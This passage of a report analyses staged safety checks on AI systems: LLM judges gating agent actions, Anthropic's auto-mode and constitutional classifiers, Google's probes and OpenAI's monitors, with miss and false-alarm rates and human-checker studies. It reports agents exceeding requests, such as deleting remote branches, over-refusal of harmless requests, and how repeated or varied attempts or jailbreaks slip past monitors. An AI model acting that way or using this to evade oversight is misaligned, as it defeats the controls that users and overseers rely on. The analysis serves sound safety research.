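| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5%, 3.2% | 0%, 19.4% | 0%, 100% |

Han and colleagues scored the judges by informedness, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. It is 0 for a judge that rejects good and bad plans equally often and 1 for a perfect judge. The eight-action window had the fewest misses, but all six judges had their highest informedness with one or two actions in both settings. For Llama, informedness fell from 0.602 with two actions to 0.035 with eight.

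The retail false alarm rates are based on only 31 correct plans, so small differences between them mean little. The effect was milder in the app programs, which supplied 200 correct plans. There, Opus 4.8 rejected 31.0% of correct plans with one action and 69.5% with eight.

Judges seem to reject long windows mostly because they lack information. When eight actions wait for approval together, none of them has run, so the judge can't see what the earlier ones returned. When Han and colleagues filled in the missing results from a recording, Llama's false alarm rate on eight-action retail windows fell from 93.5% to 29.0%, and its informedness rose from 0.035 to 0.490. Meaningless filler text did not have this effect. On the app programs, the recorded results removed only 38% of the rise in false alarms, so the rise there also has another cause.

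An operator can't use this fix, because the results don't exist until the actions run. The operator can instead check one action, run it, and then check the next. This takes more calls to the judge and makes its verdicts more accurate, even though the judge never reviews any action twice.

Han and colleagues also combined each judge's five verdicts on the same action, one for each window length. When a single flag was enough to reject an action, every judge rejected every correct retail plan. Majority voting did better, but Opus 4.8 still had a false-alarm rate of 35.5%, against 3.2% when it read the action alone. This is a harsh test of pooling because it includes verdicts from long windows, where the judges reject almost everything.

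Two other, more flexible designs had modest success. A two-stage version that used the judges' scores improved informedness in two of six combinations of judge and setting, by at most 0.05 and at 12% to 23% extra cost. Han and colleagues tuned it on the test data, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice. A rule that picked the window length based on the tool the agent was calling beat the best fixed length by 0.105 in one of the six combinations and roughly matched it in the others.

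Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, where a language model filtered a security scanner's alerts. The scanner's 91 detections on two practice websites formed about 30 grouped alerts. If the model dismisses a group, it dismisses any real vulnerabilities in it along with the false alarms. At the best setting for whole groups, the model removed 42.9% of the scanner's false alarms, and the pair caught 51.7% of the vulnerabilities. When the model judged each detection separately, it removed 47.6% of the false alarms and the pair caught 55.2% of the vulnerabilities. A better prompt raised the catch rate to 62.1%. As in any all-flag arrangement, the model could not recover vulnerabilities the scanner had missed.

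### Three databases and three joining rules

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, compared joining rules more cleanly, because they changed only the rule. They built a test for tools that detect invented or corrupted citations, one part of which contains 606 faulty references and 513 genuine ones. A program that used no language model looked up each title in three databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv) and treated a missing title as a flag.

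The last two columns apply the measured rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them faulty. Kim and colleagues consider this 2% share realistic for conference submissions.

| Rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Faulty references caught, of 20 | Genuine references flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag: one database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% | 17 | 714 |
| Majority: at least two lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% | 8 | 197 |
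| All-flag: all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% | 5 | 48 |

Flagging a reference when any of the three databases fails to match it (any-flag) does little better here than flagging references at random. The databases cover different parts of the literature, so a genuine paper is often missing from at least one of them and gets flagged by mistake. All three can also miss the same error, because a real title with the wrong authors can match in each. Flagging a reference only when all three fail to match it (all-flag) removes most of the false alarms but catches little except works that don't exist.

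Language models with access to databases can follow the any-flag pattern without anyone choosing it. Allowing GPT-5.1 up to five lookups per reference raised the share of faulty references it caught from 83.7% to 96.7%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 41.1% to 47.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1% when it could call a citation-checking tool. Kim and colleagues attribute such false alarms to a tendency to flag a reference as soon as one lookup finds nothing.

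The same lookups can work much better when used to answer a different question. Kim and colleagues' own rule-based tool, bibtex-updater, flags a reference when no source has it or when the record it finds contradicts the reference, for instance by listing different authors. It caught 82.0% with 5.1% false alarms. But they developed the tool alongside the test and treat its score as an upper bound on what such a tool would achieve elsewhere.

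### A second stage for uncertain references

*HALLMARK* reports its best results when only uncertain cases are escalated to a second stage. bibtex-updater decided 882 of the 1,119 references and sent the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five lookups on each. References that neither stage could settle counted as flagged. Together, the two stages caught 99.0% with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, better on both measures than bibtex-updater alone. On a separate public set, they caught 99.0% with a false-alarm rate of 5.8%.

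The second stage contributed less to this than the totals suggest. Of the 237 uncertain references, Sonnet called 151 faulty, cleared 2 and left 84 undecided, which counted as flags. The published counts imply that if the system had flagged all 237, it would have caught about 99% of faulty references with about 4% false alarms. When GPT-5.1 was the second stage, it cleared 11 references, at least 10 of them faulty by the same arithmetic, and the catch rate fell to 97.4%.

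Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from how the system treated the uncertain references. The score for bibtex-updater alone counts them as genuine, while the two-stage system counts nearly all of them as faulty. The comparison isn't exact, because the standalone run left 154 references undecided instead of 237. If it had flagged those 154, it would have caught 98.7% of faulty references, with 14.0% false alarms. Sonnet did settle about two thirds of the uncertain references, which would otherwise have gone to a person or stayed unresolved.

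The ranking also depends on what counts as an invented citation. Kim and colleagues report that bibtex-updater alone ranks above the two-stage system if flagging a real work cited with wrong details counts as a false accusation.

### Stages that divide the work

In some two-stage systems, the stages do different jobs. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges several answers to a question and asked which one people had preferred. The system could also decline to choose. A single-stage system accepts the judge's choice if the judge's confidence exceeds a threshold, which works only if higher confidence means fewer errors. Confidence becomes a less reliable guide to errors when there are many answers, because the judge has to spread its probability over all of them.

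The two-stage system first cuts the candidates to a shortlist. Labelled examples determine how long the list must be to contain the preferred answer at least 90% of the time. The system then accepts the top-scoring answer only if it leads the runner-up by enough to keep the error rate within the shortlist below 10%, and otherwise declines to choose one.

The first stage only removes answers, and if it drops the preferred one, the second stage can't bring it back. Both stages also use the same stored probabilities, so the second doesn't reassess the answers. This differs from a second opinion, where two people judge the same output and one can catch what the other missed. The success rates of the two stages multiply, so two stages that each succeed 90% of the time guarantee only 81% overall. Any gain has to come from making the decision easier to calibrate.

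The reported gain is substantial. The figures below are for the GPT-OSS-120B judge choosing among ten summaries, scaled to 1,000 questions.

| System | Choices accepted | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | 560 | 476 | 84 |
| Two-stage | 700 | 623 | 77 |

The two-stage system accepts more right choices and slightly fewer wrong ones. When the judge could not decline, it was right on only 580 of 1,000, so the shortlist stage must change some choices as well as filter them.

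Li and colleagues also split their data at random 1,000 times and counted how often agreement with people reached 81%. They report that the two-stage system reached it in 96.8% of splits and the single-stage system in 76.4%, against a goal of 90%. The 76.4% figure doesn't fit their other results, which put the single-stage system's average agreement at 85%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points across splits. With that average and spread, at most about one split in six could fall below 81%, but the reported figure implies that nearly one in four did. The two-stage system's advantage in reliability is therefore less certain than its advantage in the number of accepted choices.

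They also tested escalation from smaller judges to larger ones. With the shortlist stage, a chain of three judges ending in GPT-OSS-120B accepted choices on 81% of questions, compared with 70% for GPT-OSS-120B alone, and the largest judge made only 29% of the accepted choices. Without the shortlist stage, all five chains they tried missed the 90% goal. The doubt about the single-stage success rates applies to this result too.

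### What the later stage could add

The clearest difference between these designs is whether the later stage had information that was unavailable to the first. In Song's experiment, the session that answered the reviewer's questions was given only the item and the questions, so its answers contained no facts from outside the text. The answers made no significant difference to F1. When Han and colleagues supplied the results of earlier actions, the same judge became much better at telling right from wrong. Sun and colleagues tested a security filter that resends each suspicious request and reads the website's actual response, and they identify this step as a key source of the filter's advantage.

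Giving the later stage less to decide can also help. A shortlist reduces a choice among ten answers to a choice among a few, and a one-action window leaves a judge with less to accept without checking. Neither change makes the judge more capable or requires the two checks to fail independently.

When the later stage only repeats the first, the result depends mostly on how the verdicts are combined. A majority vote slightly improved the results of Song's three parallel reviews, while requiring all three databases to agree discarded most of the problems they had caught.

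Even new evidence helps only if it is clear enough to settle the question. Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 call bibtex-updater on 341 references that ChatGPT had written and researchers had checked by hand. Excluding 22 references the pair left undecided, it caught 97.5% of the faulty ones with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. bibtex-updater alone caught 92.9% with a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, and GPT-5.1 alone caught 84.6% with a rate of 28.5%. On the main test, the pair caught 98.0% but falsely flagged 47.0% of genuine references. The genuine references in the ChatGPT set were journal articles that the databases index well, so the tool could confirm most of them outright. On the main test it more often returned partial matches, which GPT-5.1 tended to treat as signs of a fake.

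## What AI developers report about staged safety classifiers in use

The experiments above mostly tested whether more review catches more errors, but AI developers who check live traffic often add a stage to remove false alarms or to avoid running an expensive classifier on everything. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described systems of this kind. Most of the figures below are the developers' own, from data that outsiders can't inspect, and each company has an interest in its safeguards looking good. But some figures come from real traffic, which few outside researchers can get.

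### A second look at flagged actions in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an "auto mode" for Claude Code, in which a classifier approves the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users were accepting 93% of permission prompts, and people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic was mainly concerned about the agent doing more than the user asked. In one incident it logged, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code repository), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server.

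Fixed rules approve actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a quick filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt. Under the all-flag rule, an action runs if the filter passes it. If the filter flags it, the same model reads the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

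Anthropic measured false alarms on its employees' traffic. It measured misses on dangerous actions from real sessions and on synthetic attempts to send private data out.

| | Quick filter alone | Filter, then reasoning step |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses (52 real dangerous actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms. It also let through about 11% of the real dangerous actions the filter had caught, and 4% of the synthetic ones.

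The two steps together had to miss at least as much harmful content as either step alone, because the pair stops something only when both steps flag it.

The published figures also give a range for the reasoning step's miss rate without the filter. In the earlier notation, the pair's miss rate is m1 + m2 − J. Since m1 is 6.6% and the total is 17%, m2 − J is 10.4%. The joint miss rate J is between zero and 6.6%, so the reasoning step would miss between 10.4% and 17% of the real dangerous actions if it read all of them. Putting the filter first therefore adds at most 6.6 percentage points to the miss rate, and it means the reasoning step reads fewer than one in ten harmless actions.

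These percentages are uncertain because there were only 52 real cases. The 17% corresponds to 9 misses, which is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs. The synthetic set is larger but covers only one kind of harm.

### Why the reasoning step releases dangerous actions

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

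The reasoning step analyzes the action at greater length than the filter does, but it has no new evidence. This fits the pattern in the experiments above, where a later stage helped most when it had information that the first lacked. Here the extra reasoning removes many mistaken objections and some correct ones.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the classifier sees, so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because they can contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic put both back in, the classifier did worse on real dangerous actions. Han and colleagues, however, found that including earlier results made their judges much more accurate. The two findings can both hold if earlier results matter mainly when an action depends on them, as in a planned sequence of purchases and exchanges. When Anthropic removed the user's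 messages as well, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The value of the reasoning step depends on how common dangerous actions are, which Anthropic doesn't report. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then among 10,000 actions the step would remove about 809 false alarms and let through one more dangerous action. But a false alarm in auto mode causes little disruption. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way, so the user may not notice.

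False alarms reach the user when they accumulate. After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the session if nobody is there. On average, a session would reach 20 refusals after about 235 harmless actions with the filter alone, and after about 5,000 with the reasoning step. Removing false alarms therefore allows the agent to work unattended for long periods.

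The same limit restricts an agent that keeps attempting something dangerous. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass 43% of the time. Similar attempts probably get similar verdicts, so the real figure is likely lower if the agent only repeats itself and could be higher if it varies its approach.

Anthropic also added a separate classifier to auto mode to catch more attacks. It scans web pages, files and other material before the agent reads them, and attaches a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. An attacker must evade this scan or get the agent to ignore the warning, and then get the resulting action past the action classifier. The action classifier does not receive the hostile text, which should make the two classifiers less likely to fail together. Anthropic says that getting past both is significantly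 harder than getting past either one, but it does not report how often both miss the same attack.

A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a clear improvement for users who had switched off all permission prompts. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably worse for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

### One classifier in place of two

Anthropic also uses classifiers to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a single classifier did at least as well as the two it replaced.

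In the older system, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's reply, and either could block the exchange (the any-flag rule). Because the second classifier didn't see the prompt, it could miss replies that look harmless on their own but not alongside the request. The replacement, an "exchange classifier", reads the prompt and then checks the reply in that context as the model writes it.

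Anthropic paid testers to look for a single method that would get around each system and extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

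The rate per query fell by about half, but chance could explain the difference. If the two systems were equally hard to get around, a gap at least this large in favour of the new one would appear about a quarter of the time (one-sided p ≈ 0.25). The real uncertainty is greater, because this calculation treats every query as an independent trial, whereas testers send many queries while developing one method.

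The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older system and Claude Opus 4 for the newer one. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little because earlier work found that robustness depended mostly on the classifiers. The exchange classifier also checked replies with a larger model than the older system used, and it cost about 50% more to run. The improvement, if real, may come partly from the larger model and not only from reading prompt and reply together.

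The exchange classifier also refused less production traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073% for the older system. These rates include correct refusals, so they are not false alarm rates, but because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false alarm rates can't be much higher. Taken at face value, the results show that one check with the full evidence did better on both measures than two checks with partial evidence, though it used more compute.

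### Stages that cut the computing cost

Cunningham and colleagues then went back to two classifiers to reduce the system's computing costs. A lightweight classifier read every exchange and sent about 10% of them to a larger one, which made the final decision. Anthropic could accept this many flags because each one led to another check, not a refusal. The lightweight classifier's threshold was low enough to flag the vast majority of attempts from earlier internal tests.

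The last system in the paper replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model already computes while writing its reply. The table compares all four systems, with compute shown relative to the oldest one.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
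| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Lightweight, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The system with the lightweight classifier used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of the saving did not come from staging. Updating the larger classifier and the software around it would have cut compute threefold on its own, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for staging. Staging could have cut compute by a factor of about three at most, even if the lightweight classifier sent nothing on, because that classifier has to check everything and uses about a third as much compute as the larger one.

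A probe removes most of this fixed computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system uses about an eighth as much computation as the earlier two-stage system.

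Testers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the systems that use less compute by safety. The lightweight and larger classifiers together had almost the same rate of vulnerabilities as the single exchange classifier, but with only 5 cases against 2, their true rate could be anywhere from about a sixth to ten times that of the single classifier. Testers in that round also had different questions and rewards. Experts outside the paid programme found methods that worked against the combined system on all the target questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

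Testers found one vulnerability in the final system in 198,000 queries, and the difference from the oldest system's rate could also be due to chance (p about 0.15). In the three newer designs combined, they found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and that difference from the oldest system's rate is harder to attribute to chance (p about 0.04). Pooling the designs after seeing the results makes this evidence look stronger than it is. It still suggests that classifiers that read the whole exchange are harder to get around, but it doesn't show that adding a stage made them so.

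Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025, without letting it affect users, and measured a refusal rate of 0.05%. The paper compares this with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first classifiers in 2025. The reduction is much smaller against the paper's own version of the older system, which had a rate of 0.073%. The single exchange classifier had a lower refusal rate than the final system.

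### A probe that adds to the classifier's score

When the probe sends an exchange on, the final system adds the probe's score, weighted 0.55, to the larger classifier's score, weighted 0.45, and blocks the exchange if the total is high enough. This differs from a plain all-flag arrangement because the probe's score still counts after the larger classifier has run. The system still can't block an exchange that the probe doesn't send on, so the probe has to flag nearly everything harmful.

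Adding the scores together helped in a separate test on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain weapons-related information. Cunningham and colleagues made the comparison fair by setting every classifier to the same false alarm rate, refusing 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. The probe and a small classifier together let fewer harmful answers through than either did alone. They also did better than two separate classifiers together, although the probe adds almost no computation.

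The probe's scores correlated less with the small classifier's scores than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. All three were trained on much the same examples, so the difference probably arises because the probe uses the guarded model's internal state while the classifiers use the text. This is some of the best evidence from a developer that adding a different kind of check helps more than adding another of the same kind. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, which may exaggerate the gain, but equal weights did nearly as well.

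### Uncertain cases in Google's probes

Google DeepMind tested a design that can correct misses as well as false alarms. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, then combined a probe with a language model that read the same prompt.

The combined system escalates a prompt to the language model only when the probe's score is uncertain, meaning that it falls between two cutoffs. The language model's answer is then final.

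Kramár and colleagues compared the systems by a weighted average of miss rates and false alarm rates over several test sets. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss, because real attacks are rare and Google wanted to avoid disturbing other users. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had an error of 2.04% and the chosen probe had an error of 2.64%. The best combination of the two had a lower error than Flash alone and used roughly one-fiftieth as much computation.

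The weighted error shouldn't be read as a miss rate, because miss rates on individual test sets were much higher. Neither check was better on every test set.

| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses on short harmful prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses on harmful requests in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
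| Misses on harmful conversations over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses on harmful requests that another model had disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

An invented example shows how escalation can make fewer errors than either check alone. Suppose 80 of 1,000 prompts get middling probe scores. The probe is wrong on 16 of those 80, and Flash is wrong on 8. On the other 920, the probe is wrong on 10 and Flash on 12. The probe alone would make 26 errors and Flash alone would make 20. A system that sends only the 80 to Flash and uses the probe's results for the rest would make 8 + 10, or 18.

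The combination beats the probe alone if the language model makes fewer errors on prompts with middling scores. It beats the language model alone if the probe makes fewer errors on prompts with extreme scores. Both can be true even when the probe is less accurate overall. In the Gemini data, the error rose again when the system sent too many prompts to the language model, which is consistent with the probe making fewer errors on prompts with extreme scores.

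The accuracy gain is less certain than the saving, because most of the confidence intervals overlap and Kramár and colleagues found the best operating points by looking at the test results. The data support the claim that the combination is about as accurate as the language model alone for a small fraction of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also report that sending 8% of prompts to Flash reduced the error below that of either check alone. If all prompts were the same length, that would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash on everything, so the one-fiftieth figure presumably comes from a setting that sends fewer prompts to Flash.

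Gemini 2.5 Flash did better as the second check than the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost. Google's work on these probes informed the ones it now runs in its public Gemini products, but the results for probes combined with a language model come from test sets, not live use.

### Confident mistakes that never reach the next stage

Escalation can correct an error only if the first check was unsure. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who work at an Indian university and a London software company, show what happens when the first check is confident but wrong. They built a filter for prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. It had three stages: a list of text patterns, a classifier based on word frequencies that needed little computing power, and a small neural network. Each stage could block a prompt,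 allow it or send it on.

On prompts from the same sources as the training data, the lightweight first-stage classifier decided about 80% of cases with near-peak accuracy. On harmful prompts from five unfamiliar sources, it passed 72% with high confidence, so none of those reached the neural network. Words absent from the training data had almost no effect on its score, so it rated unfamiliar attacks as harmless rather than uncertain.

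The neural network raised the F1 score on the unfamiliar prompts from 0.435 to 0.573. Because 97% of that test set was harmful, an F1 of 0.573 means the full system caught only about 40% of the harmful prompts. Tightening the cutoffs would send more prompts on, but these would have to include many that the classifier considers safe.

The same risk applies to Google's probe, which missed 42.5% of the disguised requests when working alone. The language model can recover only the missed requests whose scores fall in the middle band that triggers escalation. An operator can measure this limit by counting how many of the harmful prompts that the first check misses fall inside that band. Sending a random sample of the confidently passed traffic to the later stage would show whether the share inside the band is falling as users' prompts change.

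### OpenAI's topic filter and safety reasoner

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes a two-tier monitor for biological, chemical and cybersecurity misuse. In the first tier, several fast classifiers detect only whether a conversation concerns one of these subjects. If any of them flags it, a language model trained for safety decisions, the "safety reasoner", assigns the response to a risk category and blocks it if the risk is high.

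A flag from any one topic classifier is enough to send a conversation to the reasoner, but the system flags the conversation only if the reasoner flags it too. A harmful conversation that every topic classifier misses therefore never reaches the reasoner. Recognising a conversation's subject should be easier than recognising harm, because a harmful question about a virus and a harmless one are both about biology. So the topic classifiers can catch nearly everything relevant without judging whether it is harmful, leaving that harder decision to the reasoner.

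OpenAI reports the tiers' combined performance but not the recall of each tier. It describes the reasoner's performance in offline tests as comparable to GPT-5.5's. Without separate recall figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether a missed conversation never reached the reasoner or reached it and wasn't flagged. A better reasoner would help only in the second case. The test set also mixes borderline cases from real traffic, cases chosen by OpenAI's investigators and synthetic cases, so the results don't show how often the monitor fails in ordinary use.

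The card includes an outside measurement of Astra with its safeguards on. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether the system refused requests it should refuse and answered harmless ones.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that should be refused, but were not | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Astra missed about half as many harmful requests but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. The figures combine the model's own refusals with blocks by the safeguards, so they don't show how much the two tiers contributed.

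OpenAI does add some layers to catch more harmful answers. It trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers, and says the aim is to make their failures less correlated. Separate training doesn't guarantee less correlated failures, as the programs of the 1980s showed. OpenAI could test for them by running the classifiers on the harmful answers Astra gives when it should have refused.

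OpenAI also justified its layered safeguards for GPT-5.6 by arguing that severe harm requires several successful steps, with safeguards at each. If someone needed five forbidden answers and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, they would get all five about once in 7,000 tries. But a single method that works on every question removes this protection, because anyone who can get one answer can get all five. Anthropic's testers were looking for such methods, and OpenAI prioritizes them in its own tests.

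### Delay and computing cost in use

Developers publish more about how much computing their classifiers use than about how much delay they add. Anthropic calls the quick filter in Claude Code fast but doesn't say how long it takes. The slower reasoning step runs on 8.5% of harmless actions. If it took 2 seconds, the earlier rule for checks in sequence implies that it would add 0.17 seconds to the average harmless action, though about one in twelve would wait the full 2 seconds. Most of the reasoning step's input is already in memory from the filter, which further reduces the computation it needs.

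Outside figures give a rough idea of the delay one classifier adds. Majhi and colleagues put it at tens to hundreds of milliseconds per request for a neural network on a graphics processor. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, claim that a chip they have designed but not yet built would return a safety verdict in a millisecond or less. They estimate this is 38 to 39 times faster than on Nvidia's B300, which implies a delay of at most about 39 milliseconds on the B300. Delays of that size hardly matter in a chat, but they would add up for an agent that takes hundreds of actions in a row.

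A check can be too expensive for a developer to use. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23% to the cost of running the model, and Cunningham and colleagues say this limited the classifiers' use. If the older system in their comparison also added 23%, their final system adds about 0.8%. Kramár and colleagues note that using a second, equally capable model to read every conversation could double the total cost.

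Developers can also hide the delay by letting the model continue while the check runs. The exchange classifier reads a reply as the model writes it. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI monitors Astra's internal activity and pauses the reply only when that activity looks suspicious, so most users never wait. Another check then decides whether the paused reply may continue.

This works less well for actions, which can do harm before a check finishes. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour by Astra reviews the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, and can pause or end the conversation if it finds a serious problem. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a monitor of this kind would have had to finish its review within that time to stop it. Claude Code's classifier instead holds each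 action back until the check is complete.

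## Trials and field studies of people as second checkers

A cautious developer might want a person to review whatever Claude Code's classifier passes, and can work out how much this would add from figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Hospitals, software companies and screening programmes have used second human checkers for much longer, and trials there show when the second person helps and when each person makes the other's checking less effective.

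### People and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study that compared the staged classifier with human approval. An outside research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, where prompts asked them to approve commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

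The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
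| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Under the any-flag rule, the classifier and a person together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone would have stopped about half a percentage point less, and a person alone would have stopped 13.6%.

The person adds so little mainly because the testers miss most of the commands they should stop, not because they miss the same ones as the classifier. The two checks' misses are only weakly correlated (phi is about 0.09). If the misses had been completely unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, and the pair would have stopped 90.5%.

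There is still some overlap. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Because the testers' and the classifier's miss rates are so far apart, phi can't go above about 0.14, so 0.09 is well over half of the highest possible value. A person who specialised in what the classifier misses could have been far more useful, but these testers, if anything, were better at catching what it already blocked.

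In use, extra catches like those six would require a lot of reading. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to read about 175,000 prompts to stop one more dangerous command than the classifier stops alone. At five seconds per prompt, that is about 240 hours.

Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

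### How far the tester study carries over

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It published the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several plans, and agents that work for hours without stopping are a selling point for its models. The testers were also not working on their own code, and people protecting their own customers' records might read more carefully.

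The company doesn't report how many different dangerous commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the 110 that both checks missed could be mostly one or two commands repeated many times, and a different selection of commands might give quite different totals. The company also doesn't report false alarm rates for this study, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

More importantly for layered review, the two checks never ran in sequence, and the 89.6% combines their separate verdicts. If people read less closely once a classifier has passed a command, even six extra catches would be an optimistic estimate. But people may stay more alert if the classifier handles most prompts and leaves them only a few.

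Data from ordinary use agree with the tester study but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Careful readers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so this rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands get through. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command. But people often reject a plan because they want something else, not because they see a danger.

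People's settings are clearer evidence. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Many sessions therefore lack the human check that a developer might count on.

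Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, which limits the comparison because the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag, so they don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions in either mode.

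Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each call by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had earlier built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person.

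Designs like these give the person fewer and more important prompts, and the person knows that each one deserves attention. That seems a better use of human review than a prompt for every command, but nobody in these accounts measured how many dangerous actions the people caught. The person could also still get too many prompts. If one in ten actions is sent on, a session of 1,000 actions produces 100 prompts, and the testers had become much less alert after 50.

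The delay from human approval is easier to see. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If an agent needs approval while its user is in a meeting, it stops until the user returns, no matter how quickly the user reads.

### Two nurses for one dose

Hospitals have much more experience with second human checkers. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them, particularly to children. If either nurse finds a problem, they don't give the dose, so this is an any-flag stack of two people.

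*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested double checking by having pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treat a simulated patient with sepsis. The researchers planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong vial. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, lists the results by type of error.

| Error | Single check | Double check |
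|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% caught | 33% caught |
| Wrong vial | 54% caught | 100% caught |

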